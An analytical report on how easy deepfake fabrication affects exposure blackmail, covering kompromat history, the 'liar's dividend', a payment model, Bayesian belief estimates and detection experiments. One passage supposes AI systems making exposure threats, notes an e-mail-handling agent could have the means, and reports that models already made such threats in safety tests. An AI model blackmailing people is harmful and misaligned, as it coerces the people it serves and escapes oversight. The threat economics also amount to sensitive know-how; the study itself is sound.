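# Fabricated compromising material and the credibility of blackmail in the deepfake era

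## Blackmail, compromising material and deepfakes: the terms and the question

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat, most familiarly a threat to reveal something about the victim. American lawyers generally treat it as a crime of information, in which the offender threatens to cause embarrassment or financial loss. In England and Wales the offence is wider and covers any unwarranted demand "with menaces", whatever the menace. Software that fabricates realistic recordings of real people raises a problem for informational blackmail in particular. Once anyone can fake a convincing recording, the threat to publish a recording might work on many more people than before, or it might stop working.

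This report is about one kind of blackmail, the *exposure threat*, which is a demand backed by a threat to publish damaging material about someone. The *blackmailer* makes the threat, and may be a person, a group or an AI system. The *target* is the person from whom the blackmailer demands something. The *audience* is the people whose opinion the target fears, such as a spouse, an employer, voters or a court. The audience usually doesn't know it is involved, but its likely reaction gives the threat its force. For example, a man who is sent a photograph of his own affair learns nothing from it, and if he pays, he does so because of what his wife would conclude from it.

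*Compromising material* is any recording, image or document that would damage a person if others saw it. It is *genuine* if it records something that happened and *fabricated* if it shows something that did not, whether it was made by hand or with AI. A *deepfake* is an image, video or audio recording of a real person that has been generated or altered with AI. The truth of the material matters only indirectly. The target of a fabricated recording normally knows that it is false, but it can still harm them if the audience does not know this and the target cannot convince them.

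Other crimes use the same sort of files. In impersonation fraud, the person deceived by the fake is also the one who pays. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts how fraudsters used a video conference with AI-generated participants to obtain $25 million in transfers from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. By contrast, the target of an exposure threat knows at once that the material is fake but may pay anyway. A threat of violence needs no audience, because the target fears injury. A smear is published without a demand, so the victim has no chance to pay to prevent it. To an outsider, a smear can be hard to tell from a blackmailer's *follow-through*, the carrying out of the threat after a refusal.

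Extortion by threatening to publish sexual images of the target, genuine or fabricated, is usually called *sextortion*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, distinguishes between creating such images, distributing them, and threatening to do either for financial gain. On that definition, a blackmailer can threaten merely to create an image, so there may be no compromising material when the blackmailer makes the demand.

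### Kompromat and forgery before AI

The word *kompromat*, a contraction of the Russian for "compromising material", began as secret-police jargon in the 1930s and entered general use in Russia in the late 1980s and 1990s. The material can be true, false or a mixture, and it is often sexual. People may collect it long before they have a use for it, and they often want influence over a person more than money. In a well-known case from the 1950s, the British civil servant John Vassall was blackmailed with genuine material after he fell into a honey trap with men. The threat worked because homosexuality was then illegal in Britain.

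Compromising images were forged long before deepfakes. In 1862, photomontages circulated in Rome that seemed to show Marie Sophie, the exiled queen of Naples, naked and in obscene poses among cardinals, papal guards and the Pope. According to Nicoletta Leonardi, in *Lens on Women and Politics*, the people behind them were allegedly agitators for the Kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia, whose troops had defeated her husband's kingdom the year before. In her account, they aimed to ruin Marie Sophie's reputation as the young heroine of the siege of Gaeta. Leonardi mentions no demand, so this was a smear rather than blackmail. Marie Sophie loved to sit for photographers, and huge numbers of her portraits were on sale, so a forger would have had plenty of pictures of her face to choose from.

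In Moscow in 2009, someone used a partly forged sex tape to try to blackmail Brendan Kyle Hatcher, a married 34-year-old American diplomat who dealt with religious and human rights groups. ABC News' *U.S. Protests Russian 'Sex Tape' Used to Smear American Diplomat* (2009) reported that American officials believed Russia's Federal Security Service had made the video to recruit or discredit him. He rejected the approach, and the video then appeared on a Russian website.

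The video's makers mixed real footage with fake. It opened with real surveillance footage, about five years old, of Hatcher in a Moscow street, dubbed with audio of him talking to several women. Next came hidden-camera footage of him in his underwear in a hotel room with the lights on. In the final scene, the lights were off and an unidentifiable man and woman seemed to have sex on the bed. Julia Ioffe (2017), in *How Blackmail Works in Russia*, repeats the American ambassador's account that the video combined footage of the diplomat with footage of someone else.

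The State Department declined to do forensic tests, but several officials watched the tape and concluded that it was fake. Hatcher kept his post. A month earlier, the British diplomat James Hudson had resigned within days of the release of a video that allegedly showed him with two prostitutes. He did not publicly deny the allegation. Two cases with different employers prove little, and the American officials relied partly on Hatcher's own word. David Majors, a former FBI counterintelligence agent, gave more useful evidence in a remark to ABC News. He thought no one could have used a fake tape to recruit Hatcher as a spy, but that it could well damage his ability to work in Russia.

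That makes sense if we consider each audience separately. Hatcher's employer could question him, look at the tape and decide to believe him, so Hatcher had little reason to give in to the blackmailer. His Russian contacts were less able to judge, and the ambassador believed the tape was meant to smear Hatcher in their eyes.

### What AI changed

Making the Hatcher tape took a hidden camera, a hotel room, old surveillance film and an editor, which in practice meant an intelligence service. Early deepfakes needed no hidden camera or hotel room, but they still took patience and many pictures. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron give two examples in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article drafted in 2018 and published in 2019. A *New York Times* reporter who wanted to see his own face on an actor's body used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor, and the result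 was only semi-realistic. A user of a chat service said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school with around 380 photos taken from her social media accounts.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, report that people with no technical expertise can now produce sexual images of a real person from a single photograph. Cost and the risk of discovery have also fallen. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that many such tools are free or cheap and can be used anonymously.

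The choice of victims also seems to have changed. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts in early 2026 from an anonymous forum whose users request and trade fabricated sexual images, and identified 24,105 images and videos. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that increase is because a main site in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets, while the forum has no such rule. The method for telling celebrities from others was also only 88% accurate in a check of 100 images. Still, requests on the forum for private individuals outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. That is decent evidence that many people want such images of someone they know, but it doesn't show how many of them would use the images to make demands.

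### Chesney and Citron's argument

Blackmail was among the first dangers associated with deepfakes. Chesney and Citron (2018) warned in *Deepfakes*, a short piece published that February, that blackmailers might use fake videos to extract money or confidential information from people who expect to have trouble disproving them. Their longer article, posted as a draft in July 2018, added that even people who would normally have little or nothing to fear from a blackmailer become vulnerable. They might pay because they doubt that they can debunk the fake persuasively, or because they are confident that they can but fear that the correction will not spread far or fast enough.

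That last worry is partly about timing. *Deep Fakes* gives the example of a top sports prospect whose rival releases a compromising fake just as the draft begins and professional teams take turns picking new players. Cautious teams pick someone else. Even if everyone later doubts the video, the picks stand, and the prospect may have lost millions of dollars. Chesney and Citron call such moments decisional chokepoints, and the eve of an election is another. A target who faces one has a reason to pay a blackmailer even if he is certain the truth will come out within a week.

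Corrections may also fail on people who hear them. In the February piece, Chesney and Citron expected that a fake could destroy a reputation even after it was exposed, because salacious stories spread faster than technical rebuttals. Psychologists call a related effect *continued influence*, in which information keeps affecting people's judgment after they learn that it is false.

The other half of the argument concerns denial. Suppose someone has a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct. As the public learns that recordings can be faked, the politician can call this one fake, and people who have learned to be suspicious will give the denial some credit. In the longer article, Chesney and Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for what a person gains by falsely calling genuine material fake. They pointed out that, perversely, this gain grows as the public becomes better educated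 about deepfakes. They also described a bolder lie, in which the accused produces altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation. They thought this was a high-risk strategy, though less so where no one else is likely to have the technical means to expose it.

Chesney and Citron, both lawyers, forecast all of this when they had few cases to draw on, and researchers have since tested parts of it by experiment. The forecast assumes that detection remains difficult, because false accusations and false denials would both be short-lived if software could quickly and reliably tell real from fake and audiences trusted the result. Chesney and Citron quoted the forensics expert Hany Farid, who put conclusive detection decades away. In 2026 *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* still describes detection as unreliable, while the cost of generation approaches zero.

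Besides relying on detection, an audience can settle what happened by looking for *corroboration*, independent evidence that supports or contradicts what a recording shows, such as a hotel bill or a witness. It can also ask for a *provenance record*, signed data that show where a file came from and whether anyone changed it. Chesney and Citron imagined an extreme form of corroboration, in which people would pay a company to log their movements, conversations and surroundings so that it could rebut any fake at once. They did not much like the idea. The log would be a very large store of genuine compromising material about the client and everyone the client met, which would give leverage to anyone who got access to it.

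### Two hypotheses

Chesney and Citron discussed the liar's dividend mainly as a danger to public accountability. It also puts blackmailers at a disadvantage, which sets up two opposed hypotheses about how easy fabrication affects blackmail. The *reach hypothesis* is that it strengthens blackmail, because a blackmailer no longer needs to find a secret and can threaten anyone whose photograph is available. The *doubt hypothesis* is that it weakens blackmail, because audiences learn to distrust all recordings and genuine compromising material loses much of its value.

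Deepfakes can make some people more vulnerable to blackmail while giving others a way to deny real evidence. Before fabrication became easy, hardly anyone could have threatened to expose a teacher with nothing to hide. Now a pupil with a phone can, so fabrication can only have made her position worse. A minister who really was filmed accepting a bribe was already open to blackmail, but he can now claim the footage is fake.

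The audience matters as much as the target. The minister's supporters want to believe his denial and may need little persuading. A court that has his bank statements can convict him without the video. The head of the teacher's school may believe her at once, as Hatcher's employer believed him, but her pupils' parents, who hardly know her, may not.

The two effects can grow together only up to a point, because doubt about recordings protects the teacher as well as the minister. If audiences disbelieved every recording, a threat that rested on a recording alone would frighten nobody, and the reach hypothesis would fail. If they believed every recording, the liar's dividend would be zero and everyone would be within reach. Actual audiences are somewhere in between, and how much they believe probably differs for a bribe, a racist remark and a sexual image. Sexual images are a problem for the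 doubt hypothesis in any case, because they can do harm even if nobody believes them. *Deep Fakes* describes the humiliation and fear that people may feel on discovering themselves in a fake sex video, and an audience's scepticism protects them only in part.

The answer also matters for AI systems that might themselves make threats. An AI system has no police or physical force, so it cannot credibly threaten arrest or injury unless people or machines would act for it. With access to computers, it could threaten to delete files or to stop working. Exposure is one of the few other threats it could make with words and files alone. It would need something damaging, a way to reach the target and a way to reach the audience, and an AI agent that handles a company's e-mail may have all three. AI models have already made exposure threats in safety tests. A system that could fabricate material would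 not depend on finding something damaging in the files it could read, though an audience that knew the source would have an obvious reason to doubt whatever it published.

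## What a threat of exposure needs in order to work

The reach and doubt hypotheses make opposite predictions about how much a target will give up to prevent a release. A small model shows what that amount depends on. Suppose a man receives a recording of himself from a blackmailer who demands money. If he refuses, the recording comes out with probability r0. If he pays, it may still come out, with a probability r1 that he hopes is lower. If it comes out, the audience believes it with probability q. The man loses H if they believe it and a smaller amount, h, if they don't.

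On average, then, a release costs him qH + (1 − q)h. If he refuses, he expects to lose r0 times that figure. If he pays a sum P, he loses P and still expects to lose r1 times that figure. He is better off paying as long as P is less than

(r0 − r1) × [qH + (1 − q)h]

The difference r0 − r1 is how much payment lowers the chance of release, where r0 is the chance if the target refuses to pay and r1 is the chance if the target pays. If this difference is zero, a rational target pays nothing, however damaging the recording is.

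The formula assumes a single demand, but blackmailers often come back for more. It also assumes that the target weighs risks calmly, when a frightened target may pay more than the formula allows and one who refuses on principle will pay nothing. It leaves out the chance that the payment itself will come out and look like an admission.

Even a blackmailer who means to keep his word can't reduce r1 to zero. In *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, Hübert and Little (2021) model a leader who holds compromising material on a subordinate to keep him truthful. The material can leak by accident, or because the leader wrongly concludes that the subordinate lied. They mention Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, who kept videos of politicians and others accepting bribes. The videos later leaked, and Fujimori's regime fell.

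### What the audience believes

Bayes' rule shows how far a careful audience would believe a recording. Let s be the probability, before any recording appears, that the target did the thing in question. Let g be the chance that a recording surfaces if he did it, and f the chance that one surfaces if he did not. Then

q = sg / [sg + (1 − s)f]

Suppose the public thinks each of 1,000 officials has a one-in-ten chance of having accepted a bribe (s = 0.1), and a genuine recording surfaces for one in five of those who did (g = 0.2). That makes 100 guilty officials and 20 genuine recordings. When only an intelligence service can make a convincing fake, perhaps one innocent official in a thousand appears in one (f = 0.001), which adds about one fabricated recording. The probability that an official who appears in a recording is guilty (q) is then about 0.96. If f rises to 0.02, there are 18 fabricated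 recordings, and q falls to 0.53. At f = 0.2 there are 180, and q is 0.10, which was the public's estimate before it saw any recording, so a recording is no longer evidence of guilt.

The strength of a threat of exposure depends on how common the audience believes fakes are, whether or not that belief is accurate. If people overestimate the number of fakes, guilty officials can benefit from denying real recordings even while fakes are rare. People who have never heard of deepfakes will keep believing recordings even after fakes have become common enough to justify doubt.

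I have held g at 0.2 throughout, which is slightly wrong.

Fabricators who don't know which officials are guilty will also make fakes of some guilty ones. Counting those fakes raises q from 0.10 to about 0.17 at f = 0.2, but doesn't change the direction of the result.

As recordings become weaker evidence, people's beliefs about the target move back toward what they already thought. The table shows q for three reputations, with g still at 0.2.

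| Prior suspicion (s) | Fakes rare (f = 0.001) | Fakes fairly common (f = 0.02) | Fakes very common (f = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

When fakes go from rare to fairly common, they give a great deal of protection to a person whom almost everyone trusts but very little to one whom half the public already suspects. A minister known for corruption therefore benefits less from calling the material a deepfake than a minister with a clean reputation, even if both are guilty.

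Suspected people may have less to lose, though. Hübert and Little also model an organisation that outsiders know to be full of compromised people. Joining it damages a person's reputation, so a later release does less harm, which makes H smaller in the payment formula. They cite Alena Ledeneva's work on Russia in the 1990s, where campaigns released kompromat so often that voters stopped reacting to all but the most scandalous revelations. Those voters may have believed the revelations but not cared, which weakens a threat just as disbelief does.

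The payment formula also treats q as the chance that the audience acts on what it sees, while Bayes' rule gives a degree of confidence, which can differ from that chance. An employer who dismisses anyone she thinks more likely guilty than not will act at a confidence of 0.53 but not at 0.47, so a small change in f can determine whether one target is dismissed and make no difference to another.

### When lying costs nothing

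The calculation above takes f as given. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) derives a similar loss of information from the sender's incentives. In his model, an informed sender wants the receiver to believe that some quantity is higher than it is. Misrepresenting it is costly to the sender, and each further step from the truth costs more than the last. Kartik notes that the message can be evidence that is costly to falsify, which is roughly what a recording used to be.

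If lying is very costly, nearly every sender reveals the truth. As the cost approaches zero, senders who know quite different things make the same extreme claims, and the receiver can no longer tell them apart. If the sender always wants the most extreme claim to be believed, the receiver may learn nothing. She expects exaggeration and discounts for it, so she isn't fooled on average. But she also discounts the claims of honest senders, so she would doubt a blackmailer with genuine material too. This favours the doubt hypothesis, provided that audiences understand a blackmailer's incentives as well as Kartik's receiver understands the sender's.

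Real audiences include people who believe what they are shown. If a fifth of an audience believes any recording and the rest settle at q = 0.10, the average belief is 0.28. Kartik allows for credulous receivers and finds that they can restrain a sender much as a cost of lying does, because a sender who wants only a modest exaggeration does not want them to take an extreme claim at face value. This does not restrain a blackmailer, who wants the audience to believe the worst.

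Doubt also undermines a more cooperative use of kompromat. Hübert and Little recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to free his captive but fears the captive will go to the police. The captive solves the problem by handing over a compromising secret about himself. If the captive could later dismiss the secret as a fake, the kidnapper would have less reason to let him go.

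### Why corroboration matters

An audience that sees only a convincing video has to assign the same q whether it is genuine or fabricated. To tell the two apart, it needs evidence from outside the video. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a sender, a receiver and a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the sender is lying. When honest and deceptive senders send the same message, the receiver learns nothing from it and should change her mind only in response to the detector. They apply the model to network security, but in a blackmail case the detector could be a colleague who checks hotel bookings.

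Suppose q starts at 0.53 and the audience looks for a hotel booking. If the affair happened, the audience finds one 60% of the time. If it didn't, the audience still finds one 5% of the time, perhaps because the target was at the hotel for a conference. Finding a booking raises q to 0.93, and finding nothing lowers it to 0.32. On average, q is then about 0.69 for genuine recordings and 0.35 for fabricated ones. If the audience doesn't look, or has no records to check, q stays at 0.53 for both.

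This is a reason to expect blackmail over a bribe to work differently from blackmail over a sexual image. A bribe should leave money somewhere, but a private sexual encounter may leave no trace, so a lack of corroboration does little to clear someone shown in a fabricated one.

### Genuine and fabricated threats compared

To compare the two kinds of threat, let H = 100 and h = 10, in any unit of money. The numbers are illustrative, and the gap in q between genuine and fabricated material depends on the assumption that the audience has some corroborating evidence.

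| Threat | q | r0 | r1 | Most the target will pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine material, trusting audience | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Genuine material, sceptical audience | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25.6 |
| Fabricated material, payment prevents release equally well | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Fabricated material, payment prevents little | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

Scepticism reduces the value of the genuine threat by about a third, which hurts the blackmailer but leaves blackmail viable. For fabricated material, the value of the threat depends heavily on whether paying prevents exposure. Raising r1, the probability of exposure after payment, from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts that value by three quarters, even if the audience's beliefs stay the same.

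The harm from disbelieved material, h, sets a minimum on what a target would pay. With r0 − r1 at 0.4, he would pay up to 4 even if he were certain that nobody would believe the recording. For a sexual image, h may be much higher. If it is 50, he would pay up to 26 over a fabricated image at q = 0.3, slightly more than he would pay over the genuine recording if the audience were sceptical.

The number of possible targets also matters. A blackmailer who has genuine material about five people can collect at most 191 from them when audiences are trusting. A blackmailer with fabricated material needs 52 targets to beat that if each pays 3.7, and could in principle collect 3,700 from a thousand. Most targets won't pay, however. If one in twenty does, a thousand targets yield only 185, though ten thousand yield 1,850. To make a profit at that rate, the blackmailer must spend less than about 0.19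 on making and sending each threat. A person with one photograph and a free tool may well stay within that budget, though an intelligence service could not have produced the Hatcher tape for so little.

These figures also give a rough condition for the reach hypothesis. Scepticism lowers what each guilty target will pay by 12.6, and fabrication adds at most 3.7 for each new innocent target. If everyone pays their maximum, total payments rise once there are about three and a half innocent targets for every guilty one. This assumes that all targets have the same amount to lose. If the guilty targets are ministers and the innocent ones are schoolteachers, blackmail could become far more common while its hold over governments weakens.

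Blackmailers who rely on fakes also undermine each other. Each time the audience learns that a released item was fake, it has a reason to raise its estimate of f, which lowers q for every other blackmailer. No single blackmailer has much reason to hold back for the sake of the others. Fakes that only the target sees do less damage to other blackmailers, because the audience never hears of them.

### Pressure on people with nothing to hide

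Economists were studying threats against honest people well before deepfakes. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants re-election and would choose good policies if left alone. When pressure groups can harass him, he chooses good policies only in some circumstances, even if he is honest and competent. In an interview with ProMarket, Di Tella described the change to the standard theory as replacing the positive sign on a bribe with a negative sign on a threat. He gave smear campaigns and lengthy litigation as examples of the harm, and said he knew good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation.

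Since the harm does not depend on guilt, this work favours the reach hypothesis. Fabrication makes one kind of harassment easier, and Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should want pressure to be harder to apply. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2002) models groups that can use both bribes and punishment, and finds that corruption is more frequent when punishment is easier to inflict. It uses the model to explain why some countries give politicians immunity from prosecution. Such immunity blocks harassment through the courts but does not protect politicians against a video.

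*Capture by Threat* describes another possible defence: a rational public may choose to ignore negative reports about a politician's personal life. That would lower both H and h, so it would work against true and false stories alike, and the public would not have to tell them apart. But voters would also ignore the occasional true story that bears on how a politician does the job.

### Will the blackmailer carry out the threat?

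The examples above assumed r0 = 0.5. A target who has just refused may reasonably estimate it to be lower. If the blackmailer publishes, he gets no money, loses his hold over the target and gives the police more to investigate. He can instead wait and come back with a smaller demand.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) treats credibility as a problem for threats in general, including those between states. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish the victim. Punishment usually has some downside for the threatener, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a threat as extortion only if carrying it out would leave the extorter worse off than dropping it.

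The payment formula shows how much the target's decision depends on his estimate of r0. Suppose the recording is genuine, q is 0.6, r1 is 0.1 and the blackmailer demands 20. The target should pay only if he puts r0 above about 0.41. A target who estimates it at one in three should refuse, and one who estimates it at one in two should pay. Ellsberg stresses that such estimates are subjective and concludes that successful blackmail is an art.

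He lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational to do, or appear irrational (as some threateners, he notes, really are). The lecture provides no direct support for either hypothesis, since it concerns r0 rather than q. But he assumes that carrying out the punishment leaves the threatener worse off, and software may have changed that.

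A program can send a file to everyone on a target's contact list at midnight unless a payment arrives. It resembles Ellsberg's binding commitment, except that the target can't inspect the program and whoever wrote it can presumably stop it. The program may matter more because the blackmailer no longer has to spend time on each release. If publishing is also anonymous and nearly free, a little spite is enough to make follow-through worthwhile. But doing nothing takes no effort or money, and a published file is more likely than a private message to interest the police, so easy publication doesn't by itself make follow-through likely.

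Reputation gives a blackmailer a better reason to publish. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that what happens in one encounter can affect how other people behave. A gang that threatens a thousand people may gain by exposing a few who refuse, if the others hear about it. They also have to connect the exposure with the gang, so an anonymous gang can't build a reputation this way. News of a leak frightens every blackmailer's targets, so many blackmailers will prefer to bluff and let others publish. A reputation for staying silent after payment is even harder to build, because people who paid and heard no more rarely say so.

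Fabrication makes it easier, in one respect, for a blackmailer to carry out a threat without losing his leverage. A blackmailer with a single genuine secret gives up his leverage when he publishes it, but one who makes fakes can publish a first as a demonstration and threaten to make more. If the first were exposed as false, though, the rest would be less frightening.

### What payment buys

The ability to make more material works against the blackmailer once the target considers paying. When one person holds a single genuine recording, the target at least knows whom to pay. The target can't verify that the blackmailer has deleted every copy, but can give him a reason to keep quiet. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Sonin, 2008) models an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war, where neither side can bind itself to a promise. In the model, a continuous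 stream of payments works better than a lump sum. The same reasoning suggests that a blackmailer who expects money next month has something to lose by publishing this month.

Instalments do not help against other people who could make a similar fake. If there is a chance b that at least one of them releases such a fake whatever the target does, payment makes a difference only when none of them does, so r0 − r1 is multiplied by 1 − b. If b is 0.5, the fabricated threat worth 14.8 in the table is worth 7.4. A reputation for paying may also attract new blackmailers, which further reduces the value of payment to the target.

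The seriousness of this problem depends on how many people want to harm the target. Millions of people could make a fake of a particular teacher, but perhaps only one resentful pupil would bother. For her, b, the chance that someone else will release a fake even if she pays, is close to zero, so she needs to know whether the pupil will keep his word. A famous politician has many enemies, and paying one of them gives very little protection. Even then, a short delay may be worth paying for at one of Chesney and Citron's "decisional chokepoints", such as the eve of an election.

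Work on whistleblowers shows why a threat weakens when people who obey it may be harmed anyway. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider an official who relies on a monitor's reports to decide when to act against a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the official acts. If the official acts only on reports, any action reveals that the monitor talked, and fear of retaliation can silence the monitor. If the official's actions depend less closely on reports, it is harder for the wrongdoer to limit retaliation to monitors who talked.

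For instance, suppose the official acts 80% of the time after a report and never without one. Talking then raises the monitor's risk of retaliation by 80 percentage points. If the official also acts 40% of the time without a report, talking raises the risk by only 40 points, and the threat is half as strong. In the payment formula, r0 − r1 measures the same kind of difference. Fakes that come out whether or not a target pays also weaken the threat, though they hurt the target. The model assumes that the wrongdoer can credibly retaliate and that the noise concerns who talked, not whether a recording is genuine. It therefore supports the doubt hypothesis only by analogy. It more directly shows that a threat is weaker when the harm may come regardless of what the target does.

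A target can also try to remove the threat by speaking first. A man with a genuine secret can confess, but that brings on the harm he fears. Some countries have done something similar for whole political classes through lustration, which reveals who collaborated with a former regime. *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (Nalepa and Sonin, 2023) uses a model to explain why even politicians with nothing to hide may avoid such transparency, although it could show voters that they are clean. The target of a fake has nothing to confess, but she can warn people that it is coming. This raises their estimate of f in her case and does her little harm if they already trust her. A guilty target can give the same warning, which is another reason for audiences to look for corroboration.

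### Why so little blackmail comes to light

Exposure threats may be profitable even though most people know of few. People hear of so few partly because a successful threat gives both sides a reason to keep quiet. Blackmail becomes public mainly when the target goes to the police or the blackmailer publishes the material, and a well-judged demand leads to neither. Failed threats are therefore overrepresented among the known cases.

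Some releases of blackmail material also look like ordinary smears. A blackmailer who admits that he demanded money gives the audience a reason to distrust him, so he does better to leak the material anonymously or pose as a concerned citizen. Blackmail is also rare partly because it is a crime, good secrets are hard to find, and a person who knows one may gain more from the target's friendship than from a single payment.

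Fabrication probably makes blackmail more visible. A blackmailer who sends the same demand to thousands of strangers can't adjust it to what each will pay, so many will refuse. Innocent targets can also go to the police without admitting to anything. Reports of fabricated threats could therefore rise sharply even if few targets pay, while successful blackmail over real material goes unreported.

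## Experiments on whether fabricated recordings are believed and do harm

Experiments can roughly estimate two quantities in the payment formula: q, the chance that the audience believes a released recording, and h, what the target loses if the audience doesn't. To study belief, researchers mix real and fabricated recordings and ask people to tell them apart. To study harm without belief, they warn people that a recording is fake and then ask what they think of the person in it. Far more studies measure belief than harm, and hardly any of the harm studies use sexual images.

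### How often people accept a fake

The meta-analysis *As good as chance* pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants, who correctly judged 55.5% of items as real or fake on average. The margin of error includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. People did best on audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%), though the margins of error overlap heavily. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so the result covers none of the video generators released since. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still photographs of faces and found a similar accuracy of 56.1%. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones.

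How often people mistake fakes for real recordings, and real recordings for fakes, matters more for blackmail than their overall accuracy. When half the items are fake, people who call almost everything real and people who call almost everything fake both score about 50%. But the first group would probably believe a blackmailer's fabricated video, while the second would probably believe a guilty minister who dismissed a real video as fake. Several newer studies report the two error rates separately.

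Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 1,901 American undergraduates 70 ten-second videos of strangers talking. The students judged 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes to be real. Another 2,203 students rated photographs of faces and judged 67% of the real ones and 69% of the fakes to be real. Both sets of fakes came from older software.

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made fakes with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip showed one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five seconds of each clip without sound and judged 76.0% of the real clips and 47.4% of the fakes to be real. Under the same conditions, the same volunteers accepted only about 25% and 30% of the fakes from two collections made largely with older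 methods, such as swapping faces or re-animating lips. This comparison is decent evidence that fakes from newer generators are harder to spot. Comparing across studies would be misleading, because students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study accepted half of the older fakes they saw.

In *DF26*, when the open-source model LTX 2.3 animated a single frame from a real video, people accepted the fake 74.8% of the time, about as often as they accepted real footage. A blackmailer with a photograph of the target would have much the same starting material. Each clip took about three minutes to make on one data-centre graphics card. Other generators did much worse, and people caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6. But Shykula and colleagues ran the commercial systems only from written descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that the open-source model is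 better. The LTX figure also rests on just 107 answers, and sound might have helped people spot some of the fakes.

Nine automatic detectors trained on an older collection also did poorly on the new videos, and several did no better than chance. Retraining one detector on clips from a single new generator made it very good at detecting videos from three of the four commercial systems, but retraining it on clips from a different generator barely helped. An employer who runs a suspicious video through a detector would need to know what the detector was trained on.

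People seem to have become more suspicious of real audio recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players. The players caught 71.2% of fakes, close to the 72.9% in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of genuine speech, which is what the doubt hypothesis predicts. But some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, so the change in recordings may explain part of the drop. Detection of fakes also differed between old and new software. Players caught only 61.3% of the voices from commercial services, which a blackmailer could most easily use.

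| Study and material | Fakes accepted as real | Real items accepted as real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, photographs of faces | 69% | 67% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older fake videos | 50% | 75% |
| Shykula and colleagues, all seven new generators | 47% | 76% |
| Shykula and colleagues, LTX 2.3 animating a still frame | 75% | 76% |
| Müller and Choong, speech in 2026 | 29% | 64% |

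At these rates, an audience learns little by looking closely. Suppose an employer starts at q = 0.53, as in the earlier hotel example, and watches the video. At the average rates for the seven new generators, q rises to 0.64 if the video looks real to her and falls to 0.34 if it looks fake. By comparison, finding a hotel booking raised q to 0.93. If the clip is like those from LTX 2.3, q stays at about 0.53 after she watches it.

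The earlier comparison of threats assumed q = 0.3 for fabricated material. If the audience judges only by how the material looks, the average new fake has a q of about 0.47, and the most the target will pay rises from 14.8 to about 21. This is only a rough guide, because it treats clicking "real" in a five-second test as equivalent to deciding to end a marriage or dismiss an employee.

People in these tests also know that they are looking for fakes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, instead asked 200 people what came to mind after real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. People voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. Those who didn't mention fakery may still have doubted the video, but people who haven't been warned of a possible fake, for example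 by the target's denial, are probably easier to fool than the detection figures suggest.

Groh and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to the number of fakes around them. They showed 1,006 people speeches, either 20% or 80% of which were fabricated, without telling them the proportion or correcting their answers. The group that saw mostly fakes called slightly fewer speeches fake than the other group. In the model, careful audiences become more sceptical as f, the chance that an innocent person appears in a recording, goes up. This experiment suggests that seeing more fakes isn't enough to make people more sceptical. They may have to hear that the recordings were fake.

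### Video compared with audio and text

In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether fake video is more persuasive than fake audio or text, using a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, for a study in the *Journal of Politics*. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary, and placed it in a news feed. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video did not worsen attitudes to Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement.

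With older fakes, video could even help people notice a fabrication. When Groh and colleagues asked people directly whether speeches were real, accuracy was 57% for transcripts and 86% for video with sound. People relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said. In a later experiment, participants caught 83% of fake videos voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice trained on the president. Video helped because the fakes had flaws, which better generators remove. The muted clips in *DF26* suggest that many of the visual flaws are gone.

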